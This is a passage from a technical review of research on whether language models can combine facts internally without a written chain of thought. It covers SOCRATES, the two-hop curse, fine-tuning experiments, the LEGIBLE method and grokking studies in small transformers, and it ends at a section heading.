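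Another possible explanation is that the document search missed shortcuts specific to the country questions. The researchers checked this by searching Google's index of about 400 billion documents and removing any country question whose first entity and answer appeared together there. Only five models still had at least 30 usable questions. Their scores fell by an average of 3% in relative terms, so a score of 80% would become about 78%. Direct associations between the first entity and the answer therefore can't account for much of the advantage, although this check can't detect indirect ones either.

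The researchers' preferred explanation, which they call untested, is that training text combines facts about countries more often. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of such text in small models trained on short biographies of 100,000 invented people. The people were split into two groups, and each person had a friend and an enemy in their own group. For one group, the training text also included combined facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. Models scored up to 78% on two-hop questions about that group but stayed at chance on those about the other group, although they knew the single facts.

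The result supports the idea that exposure matters, but it doesn't apply directly to countries. The combined facts that helped Karmim and colleagues' models linked a person directly to the answer, without naming the friend. The document search removes that kind of association from SOCRATES. If exposure helps with SOCRATES, it has to work through the country. A model that has often read about the anthems of other people's home countries may learn to look up an anthem from a country it has only worked out internally. Karmim and colleagues didn't test this, because nobody in the unexposed group had a friend in the exposed one. Testing it would require questions about an unexposed person with an exposed friend.

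Besides having different bridges, the country and year questions start from different kinds of subject. According to the published counts, 138 of the 166 country questions start from a university, while about 90% of the year questions start from a person. Their second hops also never match. Country questions mostly ask for a national anthem, and the rest ask for a numeric country code or the country's founding year, while most year questions ask who won a prize. A year has winners of many prizes and hosts of many events, whereas an anthem belongs to one country, so in year questions the model has to find the right prize as well as the right year. The early layers that add a subject's attributes to its hidden state may also work less well for a number with hundreds of loosely related attributes. Comparing only questions that start from a university would remove one of these differences, and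 SOCRATES has 716 such questions with a year as the bridge.

When the first hop leads to a country, a model may also be able to answer correctly with only an imprecise first hop. Almost everything written about a Cambodian university, including its city, its language and the names of its staff, points to Cambodia. Its founding year may appear in only one sentence, and an error of one year leads to the wrong prizewinner. If models often come close to the right year, their wrong answers should include many winners from neighbouring years. The only such error the researchers print doesn't fit this pattern. Asked for the literature laureate in the founding year of Nyenrode Business University, Qwen 2 72B answered Albert Camus, who won in 1957, instead of Hermann Hesse, who won in 1946. One example isn't enough to settle the question, but anyone with the models' answers could check the rest.

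None of these explanations has much direct support. The two filters make simple guessing and direct association unlikely as the main cause. The remaining explanations could all be true, and the difference in the second hop seems the most serious reason not to treat 84.5% and 5.7% as a comparison of countries with years.

### Newer models and longer chains

The strongest models in these tests date from 2024. In January 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported results for newer ones on natural facts, meaning facts that a model has picked up from ordinary training text. Without a written chain, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 managed 31% and 7%. The third hop cost Gemini a little under half of its accuracy and Claude more than three quarters. (Other researchers use invented facts instead, which *Lessons from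 Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) recommends as a way to exclude memorised answers.)

The N-hop benchmark in *Think Fast* (June 2026) tests longer chains, of five and six hops. Claude Opus 4.7's normalised accuracy was above 50% at both lengths. A normalised score isn't the plain share of right answers, so it can't be compared directly with Gemini's 60%.

A later, informal test suggests another large improvement. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Subramani compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts he had made up. He told the models to "emit the final answer on your very first token" and ran each prompt at least 20 times on each model, for 540 answers per model. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. Astra scored at least as high as Sol on every prompt.

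One family of prompts asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one whose name a capital city's airport carries. From "Belgrade", a model needs three steps: the inventor, the number of letters, and the element. Each of the other versions adds a step by describing the starting point instead of naming it:

| Starting point named in the prompt | Steps | Astra | Sol | Runs per model |
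|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Albert Einstein | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

The design is useful because the last three steps never change. Even if Astra had memorised something about the airport, it would still have to work out the steps from the Danube to the airport. Its accuracy falls as the chain grows, as one would expect if it works through the steps and sometimes lacks the capacity to finish them. The difference in accuracy between the Danube and Ulm is small enough to be due to chance.

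The 20% at six steps is weak evidence that Astra can manage six. Most surnames have between four and nine letters, so a model that guessed among the six likely elements would be right about one time in six. Apart from its length, the last version may also be harder because it mentions Einstein. His birthplace is well known, but his name in a question about elements might lead a model towards einsteinium.

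The same worry about guessing applies to other prompts. One asks for a famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. Astra was right every time and Sol never was. A longer version replaces "sake" with the national drink of a country described by its flag. Astra was again right every time, and Sol was right 5% of the time. But people brew drinks from only a few grains, so a model could probably find the grain without identifying Japan. A version without the flag would show whether Astra needs that clue. Sol's failures at least show that the answer isn't obvious to every model.

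Running one prompt 50 times also measures how reliably a model answers that prompt, not how well it would do on similar ones. Subramani says the study is less systematic than a proper benchmark, and that the number of hops marked on his charts may be off by one. He estimates that Astra handles four or five hops, some of them through fairly rare facts, and Sol two or three. The comparison between Astra and Sol is convincing for these prompts, since both models received the same ones under the same instruction. He is less sure about Anthropic's models because he suspects it may be hard to stop them from reasoning in their output. If he is right, any score attributed to Claude for answering without a written chain, including those above, may reflect some written reasoning.

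### Why the scores do not form a trend

These scores don't reliably show improvement over time, because the trend depends on which GPT-4o score is used. GPT-4o scored 7.6% in 2024, Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% at the start of 2026, and Astra scored 70% on a four-step chain later that year. But on country questions alone, GPT-4o scored 84.5%, well above Gemini 3 Pro's score more than a year later.

Small models can score about as high as Gemini 3 Pro if the questions are easy. The three small models in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* scored 55% to 70% on their 20 two-hop questions, depending on the model and the phrasing. But one of the questions goes from the Eiffel Tower through France to Paris, and a model hardly needs the intermediate step to answer it. SOCRATES would have excluded this question for several reasons.

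The scores also have different denominators. Latent composability leaves out questions where the model lacks one of the facts, while plain accuracy counts them as failures. A model could therefore improve its accuracy by learning more single facts without getting better at combining them. Identifying a trend requires testing models on the same questions, with the same prompts and scoring. Subramani's test does this for two models and SOCRATES for 41, but the SOCRATES models all date from 2024 or earlier.

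### What accuracy cannot say about layers

Even a fair comparison between Astra and Sol would not show how Astra answers correctly without a written chain. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI built Astra with looped transformers, which pass hidden states through the same layers more than once. But Raschka, in an explainer on such models, treats the claims about Astra's architecture as rumours.

Looping would ease the depth problem much as back-patching does, because when the model identifies the bridge entity in a late layer, the next loop returns it to the early layers. Subramani finds this explanation more plausible after his test. He adds that a hidden state can carry much more information from one loop to the next than a single written token can. According to him, OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model rather than to looping. He doesn't consider this an explanation,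 because some specific mechanism must allow the extra steps.

His accuracy figures aren't enough to tell the two apart. Astra could just as well have more layers, store the same facts at several depths, or have seen more combined facts in training. It might also rely on the broad recall that *Layer-Order Inversion* proposes. Each of these would raise the share of correct answers. To test the looping explanation, researchers would have to change the number of loops without changing the weights, or check whether a new bridge entity appears after each loop. Outsiders can't do either with Astra because they see only its answers.

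## Facts taught by fine-tuning

The document search behind SOCRATES can only estimate whether a question's subject and answer appeared together in a model's training data. Researchers can rule out earlier appearances by inventing the facts. If they make up a person called Russ, a spouse called Hay and a birthplace called Showing, no earlier document can link Russ to Showing. They then teach the model these facts through fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a small set of new examples, so they know every sentence in which the names occur together.

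In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught models pairs of facts by fine-tuning and found that the models could not combine them without a written chain. They named the failure after the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B. In 2025 they revised the paper, renamed it *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, and withdrew the claim that models lack a general ability to combine facts internally.

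### Chance-level answers about Russ and Hay

The researchers generated 693 chains, each linking a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace. Each chain yields four kinds of example: a question about the marriage, a question about the birthplace, the two-hop question answered with a written chain, and the two-hop question answered with the city alone. For 450 chains, the models trained on all four kinds, which encouraged learning a general way of combining facts. For the other 243, the models trained only on the single facts, in separate documents, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. With 30 phrasings of each example, the training set contained 68,580 question-answer pairs.

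Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the individual facts and did well on the test questions when they could write out the steps. Without a written chain, they all scored at chance (0% for Llama).

A model that scores zero may still have made some progress, since it might rank Showing second among the cities and never output it. For the two open models, the researchers therefore also compared the loss on the right city with the loss on a city taken from another test question. The loss on an answer is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives it, so it falls as the answer becomes more likely. The two losses stayed almost equal throughout training, which means that when asked about Russ's spouse, the models were about as likely to answer with another city from the set as with Showing.

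The models' success with written chains depended partly on the training examples. When trained without the examples that contained chains, Llama did much worse at answering step by step, although it recalled the single facts equally well. Accuracy without a written chain stayed at chance with every mix of examples. The 450 demonstrated chains probably taught the models 450 separate answers rather than a procedure they could apply to new people.

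### Forcing the hops into order

According to the depth argument, the models fail because they store Russ's marriage in a higher layer than Hay's birthplace. Balesni and colleagues point out that this can't be the whole explanation, because if the facts were spread evenly over the layers, they would be in the right order about half the time, and accuracy should be near 50%.

They tested the idea anyway by controlling where Llama learned each fact:

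1. Train only layers 0 to 12 on the marriages.
2. Train only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces.
3. Train all layers on the two-hop questions.

After two rounds of this, the loss on answers given without a written chain was slightly lower but still close to chance. The staged training also made the model worse at single facts and written chains, and so did a control that trained all layers at every stage. The third step could have moved the facts again, and the researchers don't report checking which layers they ended up in. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that the order of facts across layers is the main obstacle.

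They also tried to train the first hop directly. They added a second term to the training loss:

L = L(text) + c · L(bridge)

L(text) is the ordinary loss for predicting words, and c is the weight of the new term, L(bridge). In one version, L(bridge) is high unless the logit lens decodes "Hay" from the hidden state after layer 10 of 32, at the end of the phrase describing Russ's spouse. In the other, it is high unless that hidden state resembles the model's input embedding for "Hay".

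L(bridge) fell to zero on the training questions but stayed poor on the test questions, and silent accuracy did not improve. The model had learned which name to put at layer 10 for each person in the training questions, and this didn't carry over to other people. The test questions never had a bridge at layer 10, so the experiment can't show whether one would have been enough.

### Conditions that restored silent answers

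Llama 3 8B did answer without writing out its reasoning when both facts of a chain appeared in the same training document ("Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing."). Balesni and colleagues count this as latent reasoning, but their own explanation suggests a shortcut. A model that learns to predict the second sentence from the first also learns that "Showing" tends to follow "Russ". It can then use that link without going through Hay, which is the kind of shortcut the invented facts were supposed to prevent.

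The effect persisted when sentences about the couple's heights and climbing trips separated the two facts. Accuracy fell when the text between them was about three other couples, and it fell to chance with ten other couples, though the loss was still better than chance.

The model also succeeded without any fine-tuning when the prompt listed the facts of eleven chains in random order, including the two facts it needed. It didn't have to recall either fact from its weights, because attention could retrieve both from the prompt.

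The revised paper added a more important condition, in which only the first fact is invented. The researchers linked fictional people to real things, for example by teaching Llama 3 8B that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. Then they asked for a fact the model already knew about Scala, such as its year of release or its creator. They built 17 datasets of about 20 facts each and trained only on the invented facts, with no two-hop examples.

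Llama recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without a written chain, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, and its loss was clearly lower on the correct answers than on shuffled ones. In preliminary tests, differences in learning rate, number of passes and paraphrasing did not explain the contrast with the fully invented chains.

Part of that 20% could still come from guessing. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) later ran a similar test, in which Llama got 8% right before learning any of the invented facts and 17% afterwards. Some names may also reveal the bridge. Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, whose birth country is given as Finland, has a Finnish surname. But no name suggests Scala, and comparing the loss with the loss on shuffled answers from the same test controls for answers that are popular everywhere. The model does seem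 to combine some of the facts, perhaps one in ten or fewer.

### Why the authors changed their conclusion

In 2024, Balesni and colleagues supported their result on invented facts with a test on real ones. They asked nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, two-hop questions from Biran and colleagues' dataset, and counted only the questions where the model knew both facts. Without a written chain, the models scored 0% in more than half of the question categories. They concluded that models lack a general capability for silent two-hop reasoning, and suggested that the successes came from facts that had appeared together in pretraining.

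A 0% result in a single category is weaker evidence than it seems, because the category may contain few questions. According to the revised paper, each model got a random sample of 1,500 questions spread over many categories, and the filter for known facts then removed some of them. If eight questions remained in a category, a model with a true rate of 10% would still score 0% about 43% of the time.

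The test with one invented fact contradicted the general claim, because no pretraining document could have contained the fictional person. In the revision, the researchers call models "undeniably capable" of latent two-hop reasoning. They conclude from both versions that tests with real facts can produce spurious successes, because models may have memorised the answers, and that tests with invented facts can produce spurious failures, because fine-tuning on a few hundred examples differs from how models normally learn.

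The paper's second version also changes the safety argument. The first version suggested that AI agents would be easier to oversee if they had to plan in writing. The second warns that trivia questions are a poor stand-in for the reasoning that matters for oversight, where the relevant facts may already be in the prompt.

Results on natural facts have also improved since 2024. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports 60% for Gemini 3 Pro and 9.7% for the older GPT-4. No published test shows whether models of Gemini 3 Pro's generation still fail when all the facts are invented.

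Balesni and colleagues hypothesize that the cause is a mismatch between how a model represents a name as an output and as an input. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, it learns to respond to "Hay" as an input. A silent two-hop answer must use the output of the first fact as the input of the second, but nothing in the training makes the two representations alike. A written chain avoids the mismatch because the model reads the name as text before using the second fact. The hypothesis fits the results for the invented chains well. It doesn't explain why the model sometimes succeeds on questions that link Nadia to Scala, since it also learned that link only with "Scala" as an output. The researchers say these successes surprised them.

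### Where the second hop takes up its bridge

Shi tested the same idea by inserting the bridge in the form that the hypothesis calls an input. Consider a question about the head of state of the country where some person holds citizenship, with Japan as the bridge entity:

1. Run the untrained model on "This is about Japan" and save the hidden state at "Japan" after layer t.
2. Run it on the two-hop question, and overwrite the state at the end of the description of the country, after the same layer t, with the saved one.
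3. Check whether the model now names the right head of state.

Here "untrained" means that the model has had no fine-tuning on new facts. The saved state comes from a sentence that asks nothing about Japan, so it is unlikely to favour the head of state over the capital or the currency. Shi used 200 chains for each of the Qwen models and 120 for Llama:

| Model | Nothing inserted | Best layer for insertion | Layers that work about equally well | Bridge named in the question |
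|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6% | 20% | 2–10 | 34% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3% | 26% | 0–10 | 33% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4% | 20% | 6–12 | 22% |

An inserted state works nearly as well as the written name in Qwen3, but only about 60% as well in Qwen2.5. The scores come from each model's best layer, but that layer is the same for all chains, so luck affects them much less than it does the results of the Patchscopes experiment.

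Above these layers the benefit falls back towards zero. Shi attributes this to the second hop having already begun. Later positions start copying information from the end of the description around the middle layers, and if the right country appears there only afterwards, it can't change what they have already copied. This agrees with Biran and colleagues' measurements in Llama 3 8B, where insertion works well up to about layer 10. That layer lies between the average layer at which they could first decode the bridge in correct answers and the average for failures.

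Shi always inserts each state at the layer it came from, so the late failures could have a different cause. In high layers, the state at "Japan" may contain less about Japan and more about the word that should come next. Inserting a state from layer 8 at layer 20 would help show whether the failures come from inserting the state late or from the state itself.

To find where the second hop stops using the bridge, Shi blocked all later positions from attending to the end of the description, starting at a given layer. This experiment used the models' original facts and only chains that they answered correctly. The models kept at least 90% of their correct answers when the block began at layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5, layer 18 in Llama and layer 26 in Qwen3. Shi calls the layers from the first useful ones to this point the reading window.

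However, preventing later tokens from attending to the description's last token, from the early layers on, removed only 40% to 48% of the correct answers. The models may have picked up the bridge from other words in the description or used a shortcut. In either case, the reading window accounts for only part of how they answer.

### What fine-tuning leaves at the bridge

Shi then taught models false facts about real subjects, for example that the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia. Shi tested the models on the official language of her country, which requires a fact about Latvia that they had already learned. As in the Scala experiment, only the first fact was new.

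After ordinary fine-tuning, the models gave the new fact 97% to 100% of the time but correctly answered only about 30% of 213 such two-hop questions. Qwen2.5 completed the sentence about Lipnitskaya's language with "Latvia", which is the new bridge rather than the answer. After training with CaKE, an editing method that adds practice questions written by another language model, it completed the sentence with "Russian", which fits the old bridge.

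Even 30% may overstate the models' ability to do multi-hop reasoning. When Shi deliberately trained the bridge to resemble an unrelated entity, the models still got 15% to 23% right, so they seem to achieve a good part of the score without a correct bridge.

In Qwen2.5, Shi measured the distance between the model's state at the bridge description and its state when it processes the new country's name. At layer 24, the relative squared distance was 0.70 before training and 0.79 after fine-tuning. So the model had learned to output "Latvia" without its state at the description moving closer to its state for Latvia.

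On one phrasing of the 213 questions, replacing that state with the one for the new entity raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%. Accuracy rose to 35–45% in Llama and 45–51% in Qwen3. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. This control, which the back-patching experiments lacked, makes it unlikely that the gain came merely from disturbing the model.

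### Training the bridge to look like a name the model has read

Shi's remedy, called LEGIBLE, trains the model to produce this state by itself. It adds two terms to the ordinary loss:

L = L(text) + w · (L(read) + L(keep))

L(read) = ‖h(description) − e(entity)‖² / ‖e(entity)‖²

Here h is the hidden state at the end of a description such as "Yulia Lipnitskaya's country of citizenship", and e is the untrained model's hidden state at "Latvia" in "This is about Latvia". Both come from the layer where the reading window ends. L(keep) keeps the hidden states for the same descriptions of three other people in place, so that their countries don't change too. Shi set the weight w to 3. The method needs no two-hop examples.

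| Correct on 213 two-hop questions | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, with the original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

The scoring accepts the right answer anywhere in the first ten tokens, even after the bridge's name, so some of these answers may contain a very short written chain. With a stricter score that rejects such answers, LEGIBLE falls to between 45% and 53% and the untrained model to between 30% and 37%, so LEGIBLE stays ahead. LEGIBLE also did about as well on the three quarters of the questions that describe the bridge in a way that never occurred in training, so it didn't merely learn to respond to one phrase.

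In the most informative comparison, Shi kept the layer, the weight and the descriptions the same and changed only the target. Accuracy fell to 22–23% when the target was the vector that makes the model output "Latvia", and was 25–27% when it was the vector for the word as input. Both targets resemble those that Balesni and colleagues had tried, so their failure here suggests that the earlier attempts aimed at the wrong form. The second hop may not be able to use a bridge even if the logit lens decodes it as "Latvia".

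LEGIBLE has side effects, but they are milder than those of ordinary fine-tuning. After a single edit, Qwen2.5 retained 66% of its correct answers to questions about the same relation for other subjects, compared with 42% after ordinary fine-tuning. Llama retained 46% with LEGIBLE and 26% with ordinary fine-tuning.

On the test with fictional people and real things, LEGIBLE raised Llama's two-hop accuracy to 49%, compared with 67% when the question named the real thing. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 41% and 66%. Shi describes this as lifting the curse on the curse's own benchmark. But that benchmark comes from the revised paper, where models already had some success, and Shi reports no test on chains of wholly invented facts, the case the curse was named for.

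### The second fact, the bridge or its form

In the insertion table, between 66% and 78% of the answers are wrong even when the question names the bridge, so most chains fail for a reason unrelated to the bridge. Shi had not checked whether the models knew the second fact in these chains and scored only one phrasing, so the second fact is probably missing or hard to retrieve in many of them. Inserting a state produces a large share of the correct answers that naming the bridge produces, and in those cases the models have the second fact and can use it.

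When fine-tuning supplies the first fact, the model can almost always state the bridge, but it lacks a state at the description that later layers can use as they would use a name in the text. The comparison of targets is good evidence that the state's form matters, because it held the layer constant. Where training stores the fact may also matter. AlphaEdit, which changes early feed-forward layers at the subject and doesn't use the bridge, reached 46% to 53% on the 213 questions.

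Models seem to have the same weakness, to a lesser degree, with facts learned in pretraining. When Shi inserted the hidden state for the author at layer 8 of Qwen2.5, accuracy on 758 questions about where a book's author died rose from 27% to 39%. How the model represents the bridge entity (here, the author) therefore accounts for some of the failures, but the model still answered most of the questions wrong with the right author in place.

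For wholly invented chains, trouble retrieving the second fact may still explain the failures. The models answer "In which city was Hay born?" perfectly, so they can find the city, Showing, when Hay's name is written in the question and available from the lowest layer, but they may not be able to find it from a representation of Hay that appears only at layer 10. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, from the research group EleutherAI, offers some support for this explanation. Its measurements of how much transformers of different sizes can store suggest that a model has to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions without writing out the steps, but only once if it can write them.

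Work on small models trained from scratch supports both suspicions. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), training a model to map each bridge entity to itself was enough to restore two-hop answers, which suggests a mismatch of form. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* instead traces failures to upper layers that have learned to output a correct bridge entity rather than reason from it. Karmim and colleagues found the same failure for invented people whom their models had encountered in pretraining, so fine-tuning isn't the only cause.

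Shi's insertion could distinguish between the two explanations for Russ and Hay. Researchers would take the state at "Hay" from a fine-tuned model reading "This is about Hay" and insert it at the end of "Russ's spouse". Success at the lowest layer would mean little, because inserting the state there amounts to writing the name. If the model still answered "Showing" after an insertion at layer 10, it could retrieve the second fact from that layer, and the fault would lie in how it stores Russ's marriage. If insertion worked only in the first few layers, the model would need a second copy of Hay's birthplace in later layers.

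## Models trained from scratch

Small transformers trained from scratch store second copies of facts in their later layers, but only of facts they were trained to combine. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) reached this conclusion in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They trained models only on invented facts, so they knew every fact in the training data and whether it was used in a two-hop question.

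### Memorising first, combining much later

Wang and colleagues made up 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 random facts, using 200 kinds of relation. Every entity and relation is a single token. A two-hop question is three tokens long, and the model predicts the answer as the fourth. In this format, the Imagine question would be "Imagine, performer, spouse". Because the facts are random, general associations don't help the model guess.

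The training set contained all 40,000 single facts and many two-hop questions with their answers, but without the bridge entity. The researchers built these questions from only 95% of the single facts (the practised facts). The model saw the other 5% (the unpractised facts) only on their own. A ratio describes the mix:

φ = two-hop questions in training ÷ practised single facts

With φ = 7.2, an eight-layer model fitted its training set almost perfectly after about 14,000 steps. Up to then, its accuracy on new two-hop questions about practised facts had been at most 9.2%. It approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps, a late improvement known as grokking. On questions that join two unpractised facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

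Wang and colleagues explain the delay by counting the entries each solution has to store. Memorising this training set takes about 314,000 entries, one for each individual fact and each two-hop question. A model that looks up two facts in turn needs at most 80,000, enough to store every individual fact twice. Memorising is faster to learn, but weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, gradually favours the solution that stores less.

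The explanation fits the paper's other results. A higher ratio makes memorising less efficient, and it sped up grokking. At φ = 18, the model answered 96.7% of new questions correctly before it had finished fitting the training set. Adding entities at the same ratio did not have this effect, which counts against earlier theories that grokking depends on the amount of data. Stronger weight decay also made grokking happen sooner.

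### Where the second copy sits

The researchers used causal tracing to see how the model answers. They replaced a hidden state with the corresponding state from a question that differs in one token. The share of 300 questions on which this changed the prediction measures how much the answer depends on that state.

The trained model works in two stages. By layer 5, it has looked up the bridge entity at the position of the first relation ("performer"). Until then, the second relation ("spouse") remains at its own position. Layers 6 to 8 combine the bridge entity with the second relation and look up the answer.

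When the model had only memorised its training questions, the logit lens could already decode the bridge entity at layer 5, but replacing the state there had little effect on the answer. This effect grew strongly during grokking, so the bridge entity was decodable long before the model used it.

It also explains why the model scores zero on unpractised facts. The model needs the second fact in its upper layers, and training puts a fact there only if it was the second hop of some training question. For unpractised facts, Wang and colleagues found the bridge and the second relation in the layer-5 states as usual, so the first hop had worked.

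In a different task, the model learned attributes of 1,000 entities, such as their ages, and had to say how two entities compare. It again needed training far beyond memorisation, but this time it also succeeded on facts it had not practised comparing. Causal tracing showed that it looks up both values in parallel in the lower layers and compares them in the higher ones, so one copy of each fact is enough. Since both tasks require two facts, the difficulty in two-hop questions seems to come from having to look them up one after the other.

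### New first facts and new second facts

Wang and colleagues' hardest test makes both facts unpractised at once. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* separates them, using the same kind of data and a model of the same size. The last column of the table shows the results when the upper and lower halves of the network share their weights:

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Shared weights |
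|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | about 100% | 100% |
| Unpractised | Practised | over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Unpractised | almost 0% | 97% |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | almost 0% | 84% |

Whether the ordinary model can combine two facts depends on the second fact. This asymmetry could explain why fine-tuned models show the two-hop curse when both facts are invented but do somewhat better when only the first is invented.

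The researchers looked for the bridge with the logit lens and found it at the first relation by layer 5, as Wang and colleagues had. At the second relation, the relation's probability begins to fall after layer 5 and the answer's probability begins to rise.

They then tested whether the layer-5 state represents the entity or only the question that led to it. They replaced the state with one from a different single fact whose answer is the same entity. For the Imagine question, this would mean using the state from another Lennon song and checking that the model still answers Yoko Ono. They also took the state at the second relation from a question with a different answer, so the right answer couldn't already be there.

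Early in training, the replacement usually made the model answer incorrectly. States taken from practised facts became interchangeable first, just as the model began to answer new questions about those facts. States from unpractised facts became interchangeable later, as the model began to answer questions whose first fact is unpractised. Random noise in the same place lowered accuracy, so the model needs the state. The matching timing suggests that a common representation of each entity lets the first hop generalise, although timing alone can't prove it.

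### Why single facts stay in the lower layers

To find out why the second hop fails, the researchers blocked attention in three adjacent layers at a time. On single facts, accuracy fell when they blocked attention from the relation to the entity in the lower layers, but changed little when they did so in layers 6 to 8. On two-hop questions, blocking attention from the second relation to the first had almost no effect in the lower layers but reduced accuracy to nearly zero in layers 6 to 8.

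The model finds the answer to a single-fact question before layer 6. A linear formula can predict its final hidden state almost perfectly from the one at layer 5. Training on a single fact therefore doesn't push the upper layers to learn it, because they only have to pass on the answer they receive.

The paper describes this as a mismatch of roles, in which the upper layers have learned to convert answers into output but the second hop requires them to reason. That description is probably too general, because the same layers retrieve practised facts successfully and fail only on particular ones. Wang and colleagues' simpler account, that the unpractised facts are missing from those layers, explains this better.

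In one repair, the researchers trained layers 6 to 8 directly on the unpractised facts, using layer-5 states for the entity and the relation as input. This took less than an hour, after 263 hours of ordinary training, and substantially raised accuracy on both kinds of question the model had failed. But the result doesn't show which of the two accounts is right, because the repair taught the upper layers both the missing facts and how to look them up.

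### One set of weights for both hops

If the upper layers lack a copy of the facts, they could use the one in the lower layers. Wang and colleagues mention that sharing weights between layers improved results on facts that were not used in two-hop training examples. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, layers 5 to 8 reuse the weights of layers 1 to 4, so a fact learned in the lower half is also available in the upper half, without any training examples that use it as a second hop.

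The results in the table come from this model. An appendix gives lower figures for it, with no explanation of the difference. The figure is 80% instead of 97% when only the first fact is unpractised, and 60% instead of 84% when both are. Both figures for two unpractised facts are far above the ordinary model's zero.

Sharing weights helps only if the bridge's state entering the second half resembles that of an entity the model has just read. The researchers compared the bridge's state at layer 5 with the same entity's state at layer 1 when its name is in the input. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0 in the ordinary model and 0.81 with shared weights. Shi's LEGIBLE trains for a similar resemblance directly, whereas here it develops because both halves must use the same weights.

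Storing the facts in the upper layers isn't enough without this resemblance between states. When the researchers kept separate weights and trained the upper half on each individual fact, using the plain input vectors of its tokens, the model answered nearly all questions with an unpractised second fact. But its score on questions with an unpractised first fact fell from over 80% to about 6%, and its score with two unpractised facts was only 4%. The extra training seems to have disrupted the shared representation of entities that the first hop relies on.

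The researchers repeated the weight-sharing experiment on facts about people from Wikidata, written in natural language. Models with two different designs answered 66% and 62% of the questions that join two unpractised facts. The researchers selected a densely connected set of facts so that φ could again be 7.2. The paper cites an estimated φ of only about 0.5 for 2WikiMultiHopQA, a common set of multi-hop questions. If most facts in ordinary text are similarly sparse, training will put little pressure on language models to store them twice. Facts about countries may be an exception, which would fit the high scores on the country questions in SOCRATES.

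### The same tasks with a written chain

A written chain also lets a model use its lower layers for the second hop. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) compared written chains with internal composition by training pairs of identical 12-layer transformers. One model in each pair learned to give only the answer, and the other learned to write the intermediate results first. For a two-hop question, the only intermediate result is the bridge entity, which is a single token.

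Both models saw all the single facts, but the combined training examples used only 90% of the entities. These are the scores on questions about the remaining 10%, after up to 200,000 training steps and with φ = 12.6:

| Task | Answer only | With a written chain |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions | 0% | 100% |
| Highest or lowest of three values | 91% | 96% |
| Sorting three entities | 18% | 92% |
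| Sorting four entities | 4% | 83% |
| Finding the entity that meets two conditions | 0% | 1% |

On the two-hop task, the model with a chain needed only about 3,000 steps to succeed, and the model without one never did. The model with a chain also does more than repeat training sentences. In a single fact, the relation follows the entity, but in the chain the model has read the relation before it writes the bridge entity. It still finds the right answer for entities it has never seen in a combination.

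However, the model with a chain both gets an extra forward pass at test time and learns the bridge for every combined question during training. Making the same model answer without its chain would show how much of the benefit depends on the extra pass.

Chains help less on the other tasks. The answer-only model already does well at picking the highest or lowest value, as one would expect if it can look up all the values at once. On that task, the chain mainly speeds up training. At φ = 3.6, the model with a chain reached half of its final accuracy on the highest of three values after about 16,000 steps, compared with 120,000 for the answer-only model. The chain didn't help on the last task because, although the model usually wrote the correct list of candidates for each condition, it couldn't pick out the entity common to both lists.

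Pengmei and colleagues also used causal tracing to see whether the two kinds of model work differently inside. They noised one hidden state at a time and measured

effect = log p(answer, normal run) − log p(answer, patched run)

When comparing or sorting entities, answer-only models depended most on states in layers 1 to 7. The models with a chain showed no clear pattern. This may be because the information appeared in both the question and the chain, so replacing one state had little effect.

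For two-hop questions, the researchers traced only the model with a chain, because the other model gave no correct answers. The traced model's answers depended on a sequence of states in its middle and upper layers. The researchers take this as a sign that the chain leads the model to a computation suited to the task. Showing what the chain changed would also require tracing a model that answers correctly without one. Wang and colleagues' grokked model could serve as that comparison if researchers traced both models on practised facts.

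### When both facts are in the prompt

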